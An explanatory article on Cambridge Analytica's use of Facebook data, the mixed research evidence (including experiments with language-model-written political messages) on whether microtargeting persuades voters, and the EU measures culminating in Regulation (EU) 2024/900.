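# Cambridge Analytica and the EU's rules on political advertising and microtargeting

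## What Cambridge Analytica did, and whether its targeting worked

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy, best known for its work on American election campaigns between 2014 and 2016. It was the brand name of a group of companies around SCL Elections Ltd. The firm sold microtargeting, the use of personal data to pick small groups of voters and show each a message chosen for it. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the firm had used data from the Facebook profiles of tens of millions of people without their knowledge. By early May it was in administration, a British form of insolvency. The European Commission cited the case later that year in its first measures on online campaigning, and the policy work that followed led to Regulation (EU) 2024/900, the Political Advertising Regulation, also called the TTPA. That law limits the use of personal data to target political advertisements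 online and has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

Press coverage tended not to separate the claim that Cambridge Analytica had obtained and used personal data unlawfully from the claim that its methods could change how people voted. There is strong evidence of unlawful data use, mostly from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection authority, which opened an investigation in May 2017 and searched the firm's offices in March 2018. There is very little evidence that the firm's methods could change votes, and the evidence on microtargeting in general is mixed.

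### From a personality quiz to a voter file

The scheme depended on the access Facebook then gave outside apps. From 2008, a developer could build an app on Facebook's platform and ask each user for access to their own data and their Facebook friends' data. The friends did not have to agree. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) explained that the app could read part of the friends' profiles unless they had changed their privacy settings.

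Psychologists at the University of Cambridge had already used this access for research. Their quiz, myPersonality, scored people on five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the psychologists compared the scores with the pages those people had "liked". A computer model trained on this data can estimate the personality of someone who has never taken the quiz from their likes. The researchers reported that they could predict several traits, along with ethnicity and political affiliation, with high accuracy from as few as 68 likes.

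Cambridge Analytica wanted the same thing for American voters, and in 2014 it was short of time. Facebook had begun to cut off apps' access to friends' data, with a one-year grace period for existing apps, but the firm didn't have one. It first approached David Stillwell, the academic behind myPersonality, who refused on data protection grounds. Aleksandr Kogan, another Cambridge academic who had his own app, offered to do the work. With help from the firm's staff, Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), and overhauled his app, which became thisisyourdigitallife. The ICO (2020) dated the contract between GSR and SCL Elections to about 4 June 2014 in the letter to Parliament that closed its investigation. Facebook rejected Kogan's request to keep the wider access beyond May 2015, but it left the app running through the grace period.

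A survey company, Qualtrics, recruited people and paid each less than a dollar to take a detailed personality test while logged in to Facebook. The app collected their answers and, depending on their privacy settings, their likes, posts, photographs, friend lists and messages. It also collected each friend's name, gender, birth date, city, tagged photographs and likes. GSR used the quiz-takers' answers and likes to build a model that predicted personality from likes, then used it to score their friends. These people were matched by name, birth date and location to the voter database that SCL already held. For each match, SCL received a record that joined the voter's name, address and voter ID to scores for turnout, party leaning and predicted personality. SCL's analysts computed further scores from these and used them to find groups of similar people, to whom a campaign could show the same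 advertisement. The theory was that an appeal works better on someone whose temperament it suits.

About 300,000 people used the app. Facebook estimated that it collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide, because it also gathered data on users' friends. Facebook told the European Commission in April 2018 that up to 2.7 million of them were in the EU. At least a million were in the United Kingdom, then still a member state, where only 1,040 people had used the app by one of Facebook's counts. The subset of data that GSR passed to SCL covered about 30 million registered voters in the United States.

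### What the firm had, and what it said it had

In its marketing the firm claimed to hold "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." The ICO thought this may have been an exaggeration, and the partial inventory it pieced together for September 2015 supports that view. The richest consumer file had 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. Another consumer source had about 500 on each of 160 million, and the voter files had about 50 per person. Facebook likes (570 per person) and the personality inventories that made the firm famous (10 per person) covered only 30 million people. Someone who appeared in every one of these files would have a little over 4,100 data points.

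The methods were also ordinary. SCL's analysts downloaded free, widely used software libraries, tried several standard machine-learning models and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. The models had some success with the people whose data was used to build them, but the ICO judged that they were likely much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

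Nobody has produced a record linking a personality score to an advertisement and then to a vote. The ICO suspected that some of the GSR data had been used in the 2016 US presidential campaign. It also understood that SCL had placed Facebook advertisements informed by the profiles, through contractors such as the Canadian company AggregateIQ. But it could not determine from the seized material whether any specific GSR data was used in any specific part of a campaign.

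The findings on the Brexit referendum of June 2016 are much firmer. The data that Kogan handed over concerned American voters, so in the ICO's view the campaign could not have used it. In 2018 the ICO had found only preliminary talks between Cambridge Analytica and Leave.EU, one of the groups campaigning to leave. By 2020 it had amended this slightly, saying that the firm appeared to have done limited work for Leave.EU, analysing membership data from the UK Independence Party but no Facebook data. The press took the letter as an acquittal, as in Silicon UK's headline "Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes". Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was a reply of limited scope to a parliamentary committee, and that pro-Brexit figures were spinning it as a finding of no wrongdoing. That objection is fair, because the same letter lists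 penalties of £40,000 paid by Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, and £15,000 by Leave.EU. It also describes how AggregateIQ, working for Vote Leave, used data supplied by the campaign to build "lookalike audiences", Facebook's standard tool for finding users who resemble the people on a list.

### What the law already forbade

European data protection law covered most of this conduct in 2014. Its basic terms recur throughout the later debate. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) points out that this definition is broad enough to include tracking cookies and IP addresses. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, and is responsible for compliance. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts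 things about a person, as GSR's model did when it turned likes into personality scores.

The strictest rules cover special categories of personal data, which include data revealing political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation. A controller may not process such data unless an exception applies. One exception lets political parties use data about their members, former members and regular contacts, under certain conditions. For a commercial firm that targets voters, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. Failing to object does not count as consent, and the controller may not hide the request in small print.

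Most of these principles date back to the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the United Kingdom implemented through its Data Protection Act 1998. Applying that Act, the ICO found that Cambridge Analytica had processed data unfairly and without any lawful ground, breaches that did not depend on whether the advertising worked. The Facebook users and their friends did not know that their data would go to the firm, be used for political campaigning, or be used to infer their politics. The data also counted as sensitive because the firm was predicting political opinions. The Act applied even though most of the people were American, because a British company had processed the data in Britain.

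The ICO fined Facebook only £500,000, the most that the 1998 Act allowed, while the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion over the same affair. The ICO would have fined Cambridge Analytica too, but the firm was in administration, so its creditors would have borne the cost. The ICO did prosecute SCL Elections for ignoring an order to show David Carroll, an American academic, the data it held on him, which cost the company £18,000. Alexander Nix, a director of SCL Elections, received a seven-year ban from acting as a company director.

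The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became applicable on 25 May 2018, three weeks after Cambridge Analytica went into administration. Dobber and colleagues regard its fines, of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, as the most important change. Data controllers must also assess the risks before any processing that is likely to endanger people's rights. The principles otherwise stayed much the same, and the GDPR has no rules specific to microtargeting. In July 2018 the ICO asked the British government for a statutory code on personal data in campaigns, and called for an "ethical pause" before campaigners took the new techniques any further. Dobber and colleagues suggested more precise rules at EU level, but expected difficulties because the member states have such different electoral traditions.

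### Advertisements matched to personality

Microtargeting is worth its cost only if people differ in what persuades them. Dobber and colleagues imagine a Green Party campaigning in an Amsterdam neighbourhood where some voters want cheap solar panels and others want cars out of the city centre. Paying to find out who belongs to which group makes sense if each group responds best to its own message, but not if the solar panel message wins over everyone.

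The classic field test of personality targeting came out of the myPersonality project. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, including Stillwell, ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook for *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by likes associated with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts. In the first study, they wrote introverted and extraverted advertisements for a beauty retailer and showed both kinds to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw the version that matched their audience were 1.54 times as likely to buy, although no more likely to click. That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached instead of 10.

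The other two studies were smaller and had smaller effects. Among 84,176 people who saw advertisements for a crossword app, matching the advertisement to the viewer's level of openness raised installations by a factor of 1.31. The gain came from people low in openness, and matching made no significant difference for those high in openness. In the third study, with 534,250 people, an advertisement written for introverts outperformed a game company's standard text by a factor of 1.15.

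These figures can't reliably be read as the effect of the message. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform's system decides who within that audience sees each advertisement, based partly on its content. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of the advertisement from the effect of the delivery system. For example, if the extraverted advertisement does well with a certain kind of shopper, the system may show it to more of them, and sales would rise even if the advertisement changed nobody's mind. The reach figures in the crossword study are consistent with this problem. In the low-openness audience, one version reached 8,926 people and the other 18,210. Uneven numbers do not prove that the groups differed, but the studies lacked the random assignment that would have settled the question.

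The studies also tested ads for products such as lipstick and puzzles, rather than political ads. Facebook soon learns whether a user bought a product and can keep adjusting its targeting. David Rand, a professor at MIT, has pointed out that political campaigns rarely get such feedback because reliable information about attitudes and votes is hard to get.

In 2023 Rand and other researchers, led by Ben Tappin, directly tested the commercial promise of microtargeting in politics. They compared it with trying out many messages and showing everyone the best one, as a sensible campaign would do anyway. According to MIT News' *Study*, the university's account of the work, more than 23,000 people first saw either basic information or one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which video would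 work on whom. In a second phase, over 5,000 new participants saw the best video overall, a random one, one the model picked for them, or only the basic information. Picking videos by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more persuasive than showing everyone the best single video. Using more characteristics, up to four, did not increase persuasion further.

Targeting therefore worked, but making it "micro" did not help. A campaign can send different messages to Democrats and Republicans without data from 87 million Facebook profiles. The 70 per cent gain is also something like an upper limit, because the gain varied considerably between the two policies and shrank in a further experiment that modelled a less common kind of campaign.

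### Messages written by language models

Tappin's team could only choose among finished videos. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can write a new message for every reader, and by 2023 many people expected this to make microtargeting far stronger. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested the idea on 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten details about themselves, such as age, religion and party. For some of them, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then used one to nine of those details to write a 200-word argument on one of four political issues. Others got an argument written without personal details or with false ones, and a control group got no argument.

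The tailored arguments moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arguments tailored to false information about the reader moved opinion by 3.12 points, which was not significantly different from the 4.83 for accurate tailoring. On two issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, the untailored message did significantly better. Giving the model nine facts about the reader instead of one made no measurable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations, including that the model may have written to a stereotype, such as the religious older woman, and put off real people in that group. They tested one model with one kind of prompt, on a sample that leaned Democratic, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what such systems can do.

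Later studies have mostly reached similar conclusions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that messages from a language model shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no demonstrable extra effect from microtargeting or from a conversation with the model. LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reported much the same for climate messages tailored to individuals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals personalised for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a campaign with inaccurate data may do better with generic appeals.

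Other studies do find an advantage. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies in which political advertisements were slightly but consistently more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that the advantage persisted despite a pop-up warning, which is a problem for any law that relies on labels. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated messages that suited their political ideology as more persuasive and were willing to give slightly more to the politician behind them.

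The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Hackenburg and Margetts compared people's opinions on an issue with those of a control group. The personality studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats that rating and a change of attitude as separate outcomes, since people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. The difference in measures does not explain all of the disagreement. *Sensed but Not Told* also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponent, out-argued human debaters, so tailoring may matter more in a live exchange than in a fixed message.

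The claim that generic messages can persuade people has held up better. In an experiment that began in August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with short videos of human advocates, all arguing for immigration. The chatbots shifted opinion by 0.203 scale points and the videos by 0.135. Limits on the use of personal data would do little to reduce that kind of persuasion.

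### From a survey to an election

A calculation in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* shows how easily such results can be exaggerated. It estimates that for every 100,000 people who see an advertisement that fits their personality, 2,490 more would be persuaded, and elections are often decided by smaller margins. But it counts people as "persuaded" if their rating of the advertisement crosses the midpoint of a five-point scale. Moving from just under three to just over three does not mean that someone has switched parties. The calculation also does not account for opposing campaigns, which can buy the same tools.

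Most of these experiments share further limits. Participants read the message because the survey put it in front of them, and in Hackenburg and Margetts' design they gave their opinion straight afterwards, with no rival message or weeks of campaigning in between. The message was usually about a single policy, and people change their minds more easily about a policy than about a familiar candidate. Many of the participants were American, and a party in a European multi-party system faces different choices. Metson observes in *The behavioural effects of individual-level message tailoring* that the effects on behaviour remain poorly understood because most of the literature rests on survey experiments. The experiments can show whether tailoring adds anything under favourable conditions, but not how many votes it moved in 2016.

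The nearest thing to evidence from a real election is a study of turnout. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) had about 13,500 Americans install a tool that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 presidential election, then checked official records to see whether they had voted. Advertisements that discouraged voting went disproportionately to non-white voters in minority-majority counties of closely fought states. After adjusting for 35 characteristics, they found that turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among people who had seen such advertisements than among those who had not.

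Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection cannot explain the gap because users do not choose their advertisements. But advertisers choose their audiences, and a group that wants to keep people from voting has good reason to target those who are already wavering. Adjusting for the 35 characteristics removes this bias only to the extent that they capture it. The study also does not concern Cambridge Analytica. The sponsors were campaigns that had filed no reports with the US authorities. When Russia's Internet Research Agency told Black voters on Facebook to boycott the election, it found them by selecting interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." from the platform's own menu.

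## The Commission's response, from the 2018 election measures to the 2020 Democracy Action Plan

The European Commission announced its first measures on online campaigning on 12 September 2018, eight months before the next elections to the European Parliament. It published a Communication explaining its plans, a Recommendation to member states and parties, and guidance on how the GDPR applies to elections. It also proposed a law to penalise European political parties that take advantage of data protection breaches. Only the proposed law could create new legal obligations. Member states run elections in the EU, even those to the European Parliament, so the Commission was mostly limited to advising and coordinating.

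### The September 2018 package

The European Commission's Communication *Securing free and fair European elections* (2018) treats Cambridge Analytica as one of several dangers to elections. It begins with attacks on electoral infrastructure and mass disinformation campaigns, including campaigns by foreign states. It then warns that cyberattacks and the misuse of personal data could damage the integrity of elections, and calls the "Facebook/Cambridge Analytica" affair "a case in point". Offline campaigns face spending limits, rules on identifying who paid for an advertisement, and in some countries a silence period just before the vote. The Commission wanted the same safeguards to apply online before May 2019.

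The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Union data protection law* (2018) names Cambridge Analytica five times, and several of its points match what happened with Aleksandr Kogan's personality quiz. The guidance treats political opinions that a model infers from harmless data as special categories of personal data, just as if the person had stated them. A party that receives data from someone else must check that the supplier obtained it lawfully. Campaigns may not reuse data that brokers or platforms collected for commercial purposes unless they have a new legal ground, such as consent. Campaigns must also tell people that they are being profiled and explain the consequences. The exception for parties' own members and regular contacts does not cover voters they hope to win over.

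The Commission was explaining rules that had applied since May, not making new law. Its most ambitious reading concerned automated decisions. The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions require explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards. The Commission argued that a personalised message could have a sufficiently significant effect if it might stop someone from voting or make them vote a certain way. The legal position therefore depends partly on how well microtargeting works. The gains in the experiments were small and inconsistent, so a campaign could argue that its advertisements have no significant effect on anyone. But the Commission referred only to a "possible effect", so on its reading a regulator would not have to prove that votes had changed.

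The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 12.9.2018 on election cooperation networks* (2018) covered coordination and disclosure. The Commission asked each member state to form a network of its electoral, data protection, media and cybersecurity authorities. Each network would share information about threats and appoint a contact point for a European network. This addressed a practical problem, since a data protection authority might uncover a breach that mattered to an election but have no power over campaigns.

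The Commission also asked parties to make their paid online advertisements easy to recognise and to publish them on their websites, along with their spending and any targeting criteria used. This was only a request in 2018, although the Commission wanted member states to apply sanctions to parties that were not transparent. The Political Advertising Regulation later made such disclosure compulsory. Seven of the Recommendation's nineteen points are about cybersecurity, and none of them mentions Cambridge Analytica.

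### A penalty for European political parties

The proposed law became the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2019/493* (2019). It covers European political parties, which are alliances of national parties, and the foundations affiliated with them. An independent EU body, the Authority for European political parties and European political foundations, registers these organisations and can penalise them. The procedure runs as follows:

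1. A national data protection authority decides that a person or organisation has broken data protection rules. The offender does not have to be a party, and could be a consultancy.
2. The Authority learns of the decision. If there are reasonable grounds to link the breach to a European party's political activities in a European Parliament election, the Authority must refer the matter to a committee of independent experts. It has one month to do so.
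3. The committee gives its opinion on whether the party deliberately influenced the election, or tried to, by taking advantage of the breach. It may request documents and ask to hear the party's representatives.
4. The Authority considers the opinion, decides whether to impose a penalty, and publishes its reasons. If the original data protection decision is later overturned, the party can ask for a review.

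According to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2019), a penalised party would be fined 5 per cent of its annual budget and could not apply for the next year's EU funding. Losing the funding could hurt more than the fine, because EU money could at the time cover up to 90 per cent of a European party's eligible spending.

According to Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work, members approved the amendment by 586 votes to 55, with 24 abstentions. It took effect on 27 March 2019, about two months before the European elections. The EU later replaced the underlying law with *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2025/2445* (2025), in force since 28 December 2025. The procedure is the same, but the fine for a single breach is now up to 5 per cent of the annual budget. It rises to between 10 and 15 per cent for a repeated breach and can reach 20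 per cent after that. A party that reports itself before an investigation opens and corrects the breach pays a third of the usual percentage.

The procedure covers only elections to the European Parliament, so it would not have applied to the Brexit referendum or the 2016 US presidential election, the two votes that made Cambridge Analytica famous. It applies only to the European alliances, although national parties choose the candidates and do most of the campaigning. For national parties, the Commission could only recommend that member states introduce penalties. The procedure is also likely to be slow, because it cannot begin until a data protection authority has made a decision. The ICO took more than three years to complete its investigation of Cambridge Analytica and the campaigns around it.

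### The Code of Practice on Disinformation

In April 2018 the Commission called for a voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation for platforms instead of proposing a law, and in May it convened a forum to draft the code. Large platforms, advertisers and the advertising industry wrote the text, while representatives of the media and civil society gave an opinion on it. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign.

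The Commission wanted the Code to make political advertising transparent and to restrict the options for targeting it, but the specific commitments were mostly about transparency. Platforms agreed to label political advertisements and disclose them publicly, and the disclosure could include the sponsor's name and the amount spent. For "issue-based" advertisements, which take a position on a subject such as migration without mentioning a candidate, they promised only to make reasonable efforts to find a way to disclose them. Other commitments dealt with fake accounts, automated accounts and the advertising income of websites that spread disinformation. The Code did not provide for fines, and a company that disliked a commitment could leave.

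### What the Parliament demanded

The European Parliament wanted to go further. Its civil liberties committee held three hearings on the scandal in June and July 2018. Facebook declined to send staff whom members considered senior or technically qualified enough. Agence Europe's *MEPs call for full European audit of Facebook's data protection level* reports that the committee approved a draft resolution on 10 October by 41 votes to 10, with one abstention. The full Parliament adopted it on 25 October.

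The European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of Facebook users' data by Cambridge Analytica* (2018) called for a ban on profiling for political and electoral purposes, including profiling from online behaviour that might reveal someone's politics. Members also wanted EU bodies to fully audit Facebook, and member states to require "digital imprints", labels showing who is behind an online campaign advertisement. They wanted the Commission to propose legislation if the advertising industry could not agree on voluntary codes with deterrent measures. They also called for suspending Privacy Shield, which allowed companies to send Europeans' data to the United States, until the American authorities complied with its terms.

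The resolution was not binding, and one of its premises was weak. Members thought both sides in the Brexit referendum might have used the data Cambridge Analytica obtained from Facebook, although the firm's data concerned American voters.

In the debate two days before the vote, members disagreed about the remedy. The European Parliament's *Uporaba podatkov uporabnikov Facebooka s strani Cambridge Analytica* (2018) is the verbatim record, under its Slovenian title. Ska Keller, speaking for the Greens, said that transparency was not enough and called for a ban on microtargeting in political advertising. Cornelia Ernst, for the Left, wanted to prohibit targeted advertising at least during election periods. Daniel Dalton, a British Conservative, preferred to give the GDPR time to work. He warned colleagues not to fool themselves that manipulation on Facebook had caused Brexit or the election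 of Donald Trump.

Some speakers assumed that profiling was powerful. Udo Bullmann, who led the Socialists, told the chamber that 300 likes are enough to know someone as well as their spouse does. Even if that is accurate, being able to predict people's characteristics does not mean being able to change their votes.

In its formal reply, the Commission referred members to the GDPR guidance but did not commit to a ban on profiling. It concluded that Privacy Shield still gave adequate protection. On the advertising industry, it pointed to a new expert group that would study online platforms. In the debate, Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, had called the scandal a "wake-up call", but she also said that Europe now had powerful tools that did not exist at the time of the breaches. She saw enforcing them as the priority.

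### The elections of May 2019

The elections were the first real test of the Code. Facebook, Google and Twitter opened public archives of political advertisements in the months before the vote. These archives let journalists and researchers see advertisements that only a small group of voters would otherwise have seen, but national media regulators who checked them for the Commission found them incomplete. Google and Twitter left out issue-based advertisements. Facebook included them, but gave spending only in broad ranges. It showed the age, sex and location of the people who had seen an advertisement, but not how the advertiser had selected them. Mozilla, a signatory of the Code, complained that the search tool Facebook offered researchers was inadequate.

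Because of these gaps, researchers could study what campaigns said but not whether they had used personal data lawfully, which was the problem raised by the Cambridge Analytica case. If a campaign had uploaded a list of voters chosen by predicted personality, Facebook's archive would have shown the advertisement and roughly who saw it, but nothing about the list.

National laws caused other problems. France bans paid election advertising for six months before a vote, while many other member states had few rules written for online campaigns. A French law of December 2018 also required platforms to disclose who was paying for advertisements on matters of public debate before an election. Twitter decided it would be simpler to refuse all such advertisements. It then blocked a French government campaign that encouraged people to vote, and allowed it only after protests.

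Facebook's rules made it hard to campaign across borders. To keep out foreign interference, the company required political advertisers to register in the country where their advertisements would appear. A European party based in Brussels therefore needed a registered advertiser in each of the 28 member states to run a single EU-wide campaign. In April 2019, the most senior officials of the Parliament, the Commission and the Council protested to Facebook that the rule would obstruct a European election. Facebook made an exception for EU institutions and European parties shortly before the vote. The original rule had a sensible purpose, but a private company had been able to decide who could campaign across the EU and to reverse that decision within weeks.

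### The Action Plan of December 2020

The Commission reviewed the elections in June 2020 and the Code that September. It found that signatories applied the Code unevenly and lacked common definitions, and that self-regulation had limits. On 3 December 2020 it published the European Democracy Action Plan, which covered elections, media freedom and disinformation.

In the plan, the Commission promised to propose a law in 2021 on the transparency of sponsored political content. The law would build on the Digital Services Act, the general law on online platforms that the Commission was about to propose, and would place duties on those who pay for, produce or distribute political advertisements. The Commission also planned to strengthen the Code and to revise the rules on European political parties, a revision that later led to the 2025 regulation.

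In 2020 the Commission committed to disclosure rules but was more cautious about targeting. It said it would look at further restrictions on microtargeting and psychological profiling in politics, but did not yet say what they would be. Its proposal of November 2021 contained both disclosure rules and limits on the use of personal data.

### How far the scandal caused the measures

The link to Cambridge Analytica is strongest for the GDPR guidance and the penalty on European parties. The guidance draws openly on the first findings about the scandal. The preamble to the 2019 regulation refers only to "recent events" that had shown the risks of unlawful data use, but Cambridge Analytica was by far the best-known example. Even for these measures, officials described the background differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, wrote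 in its opinion that the package responded to new challenges in online communication and to revelations "such as" Cambridge Analytica (EDPS, 2019). The European Parliament's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 1141/2014*, a page that tracks the law's progress, gives the context as mass online disinformation.

The election networks began to form before the scandal. On 14 February 2018, a month before the newspaper reports, the Commission invited national authorities to meet that spring. The Commission recalled in September that it had also encouraged them to identify good ways of handling cyber incidents and disinformation.

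The Code of Practice also began separately from the scandal. The Commission called for it on 26 April 2018, about six weeks after the story broke, but its own expert group on disinformation had recommended a code on 12 March, a few days before the reports appeared. Facebook had announced its plans for more transparent political advertising in 2017, after it discovered that Russia's Internet Research Agency had bought advertisements on the platform. The scandal made these projects more urgent.

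How much the law promised in 2020 owed to Cambridge Analytica depends on the part of the law. The Commission had maintained in 2018 that the GDPR, adopted two years before the scandal, provided the tools to deal with unlawful data use in elections. On that view, the remaining problem was enforcement. Sophia in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal, made this point in the Parliament when she said that her country's data protection authority had about 150 staff and could not take on Facebook. The case for new disclosure rules came mainly from what went wrong in 2019, and the EU would probably have adopted such rules without Cambridge Analytica.

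Limits on targeting are harder to imagine without the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The firm had advertised psychological profiling, and the Parliament had demanded a ban in a resolution about the scandal. By the time of the Action Plan, the ICO's findings had weakened the claim that such profiling could swing elections, but not the objection to using people's data for politics without their knowledge.

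## The 2024 Regulation and its limits on targeting

Under the Political Advertising Regulation, a campaign may use personal data to target online advertisements only if the data came from the people it wants to reach and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The Regulation forbids profiling with special categories of personal data even if the people concerned agree. Over two years of negotiation, the rules became stricter than those in the Commission's first draft.

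### From the draft to the final text

The Commission published its proposal on 25 November 2021. Ó Fathaigh (2022) reported in *Proposal for a regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* that the Commission planned to have the law fully in place by April 2023, a year before the next European elections. The draft articles, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)731* (2024), prohibited targeting with special categories of personal data but kept two of the GDPR's exceptions, one for explicit consent and one for parties' members and regular contacts. The draft would therefore have removed only a few other exceptions, such as the one for opinions that people had made public themselves.

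For all other personal data, the draft required campaigns to keep records and explain their methods, but it added no consent requirement. A party could have bought consumer data from a broker if it complied with the GDPR and disclosed its use of third-party data.

In January 2022 the EDPS called for a full ban on political microtargeting based on interests that people's online behaviour may reveal, and for a ban on political targeting based on pervasive tracking. *Not everything is allowed in politics*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, criticised the draft regulation for lifting its ban whenever someone gave explicit consent.

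There are two good reasons to doubt that consent is enough. First, people often agree to things online without understanding them, and legislators acknowledged in the final text that misleading information and unclear consent agreements are common in online advertising. Second, consent protects only the person who gives it. If a party promises cheaper fuel to drivers and fewer cars to cyclists, neither group can easily spot the contradiction, even if everyone has agreed to be targeted.

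Human rights law, however, strongly protects political speech, including paid speech, and targeting can help campaigns reach people who want to hear from them. Van Drunen writes in *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)* that targeting can be an efficient way for small Dutch parties representing ethnic or religious groups to reach their voters. Strict limits could also favour large parties and platforms, which can more easily collect data and consent directly. Van Drunen presents these as possible drawbacks that researchers should investigate, not as established effects.

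The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, took a position close to the Commission's. According to the European Parliament's history of the law, they agreed in December 2022 to allow targeting with sensitive data if people consented separately and expressly to political advertising, but not for minors. Members of the Parliament proposed 686 amendments, including one to restrict targeting to data that people had explicitly provided for online political advertising. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 2 February 2023.

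The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 6 November 2023. It was stricter on sensitive data than the Council's position, because consent no longer lifted the ban on profiling, and stricter on ordinary data than the Commission's draft. But it still allowed targeting with ordinary data if people consented, so the EDPS did not get the full ban it wanted. The Parliament approved the text on 27 February 2024 and the Council on 11 March, and their presidents signed it two days later.

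Most of the rules applied only from 10 October 2025, too late for the European elections of June 2024. One rule that did apply before those elections forbids providers from refusing a European political party solely because of where it is established. It addresses a problem that arose in 2019, when Facebook required a registered advertiser in every member state.

### What the definitions cover

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines two categories of political advertising. The first covers messages by or for a political actor, such as a party, candidate or minister, unless they are purely private or commercial. The second covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" a vote, voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process. The Commission's draft required only that such messages be "liable" to influence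 these. The breadth of the second category is still disputed.

The definition covers messages that someone would normally pay to have prepared or distributed, as well as a campaign's in-house work. It excludes opinions expressed in a personal capacity, unpaid editorial content and official information about how to vote. Only the targeting rules apply to in-house work. A party that sorts voters on its own computers and emails them itself must therefore comply with those rules, even if it hasn't hired anyone.

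Targeting techniques use personal data to address a political advertisement only to certain people, or to exclude them. Ad-delivery techniques use automated optimisation and personal data to increase an advertisement's reach, and can determine who sees it. The difference matters because the advertiser does not fully control who sees an advertisement, as in the Facebook experiments on personality. The Commission's draft covered both techniques under one definition. *Targeting and amplification in online political advertising* (2022), by the European Partnership for Democracy, criticised this because the two processes pose different problems. The final text defines them separately but applies the same conditions to both.

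### The conditions in Article 18

Article 18 sets three conditions for online political advertising, and a campaign must meet all of them.

The controller must have collected the data from the person concerned. This rules out lists from data brokers, shops or other campaigns, even if the supplier obtained them lawfully. It is less clear how the condition applies to platforms. A platform that records what its users click on has arguably collected that data from them, but it is harder to say the same of what it infers about them.

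The person whose data is used must also have given separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. A campaign needs this consent even if the person's profile is public. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If someone has refused through an automated signal, such as a browser setting, the controller may not ask again unless circumstances have changed substantially.

People who refuse must get an equivalent way to use the service. Article 18 describes this as using it "without receiving political advertising", which read literally means no political advertisements. The recitals, the explanatory statements before the articles, refer instead to an alternative without the data processing. That would leave room for untargeted advertisements, which a party could still use to reach people who refuse.

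Finally, the techniques may not involve profiling that uses special categories of personal data. Recital 77 rules out the GDPR's exceptions, including explicit consent. The ban also covers inferred beliefs, as the Commission's 2018 guidance on the GDPR did, and under recital 79 it applies whether or not the inference is correct. Data that reveals something sensitive is covered whatever the category is called. Van Drunen describes a case from the 2024 European elections, in which the Belgian far-right party Vlaams Belang excluded people interested in African countries or Turkish football clubs from seeing its advertisements. Such interests can easily serve as proxies for ethnic origin, and exclusion counts as targeting.

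Article 18 also prohibits using the data of anyone the controller knows with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below the voting age. Where the voting age is 18, this covers people under 17. Controllers do not have to collect extra data to check someone's age.

Parties, foundations, associations and other non-profit bodies are exempt when they write to their members, former members or newsletter subscribers. They may use only subscription data that these people provided, and they may not use it to select who gets which message. A party can send every subscriber the same newsletter without the special consent, but it cannot use the exemption to send one version to pensioners and another to students.

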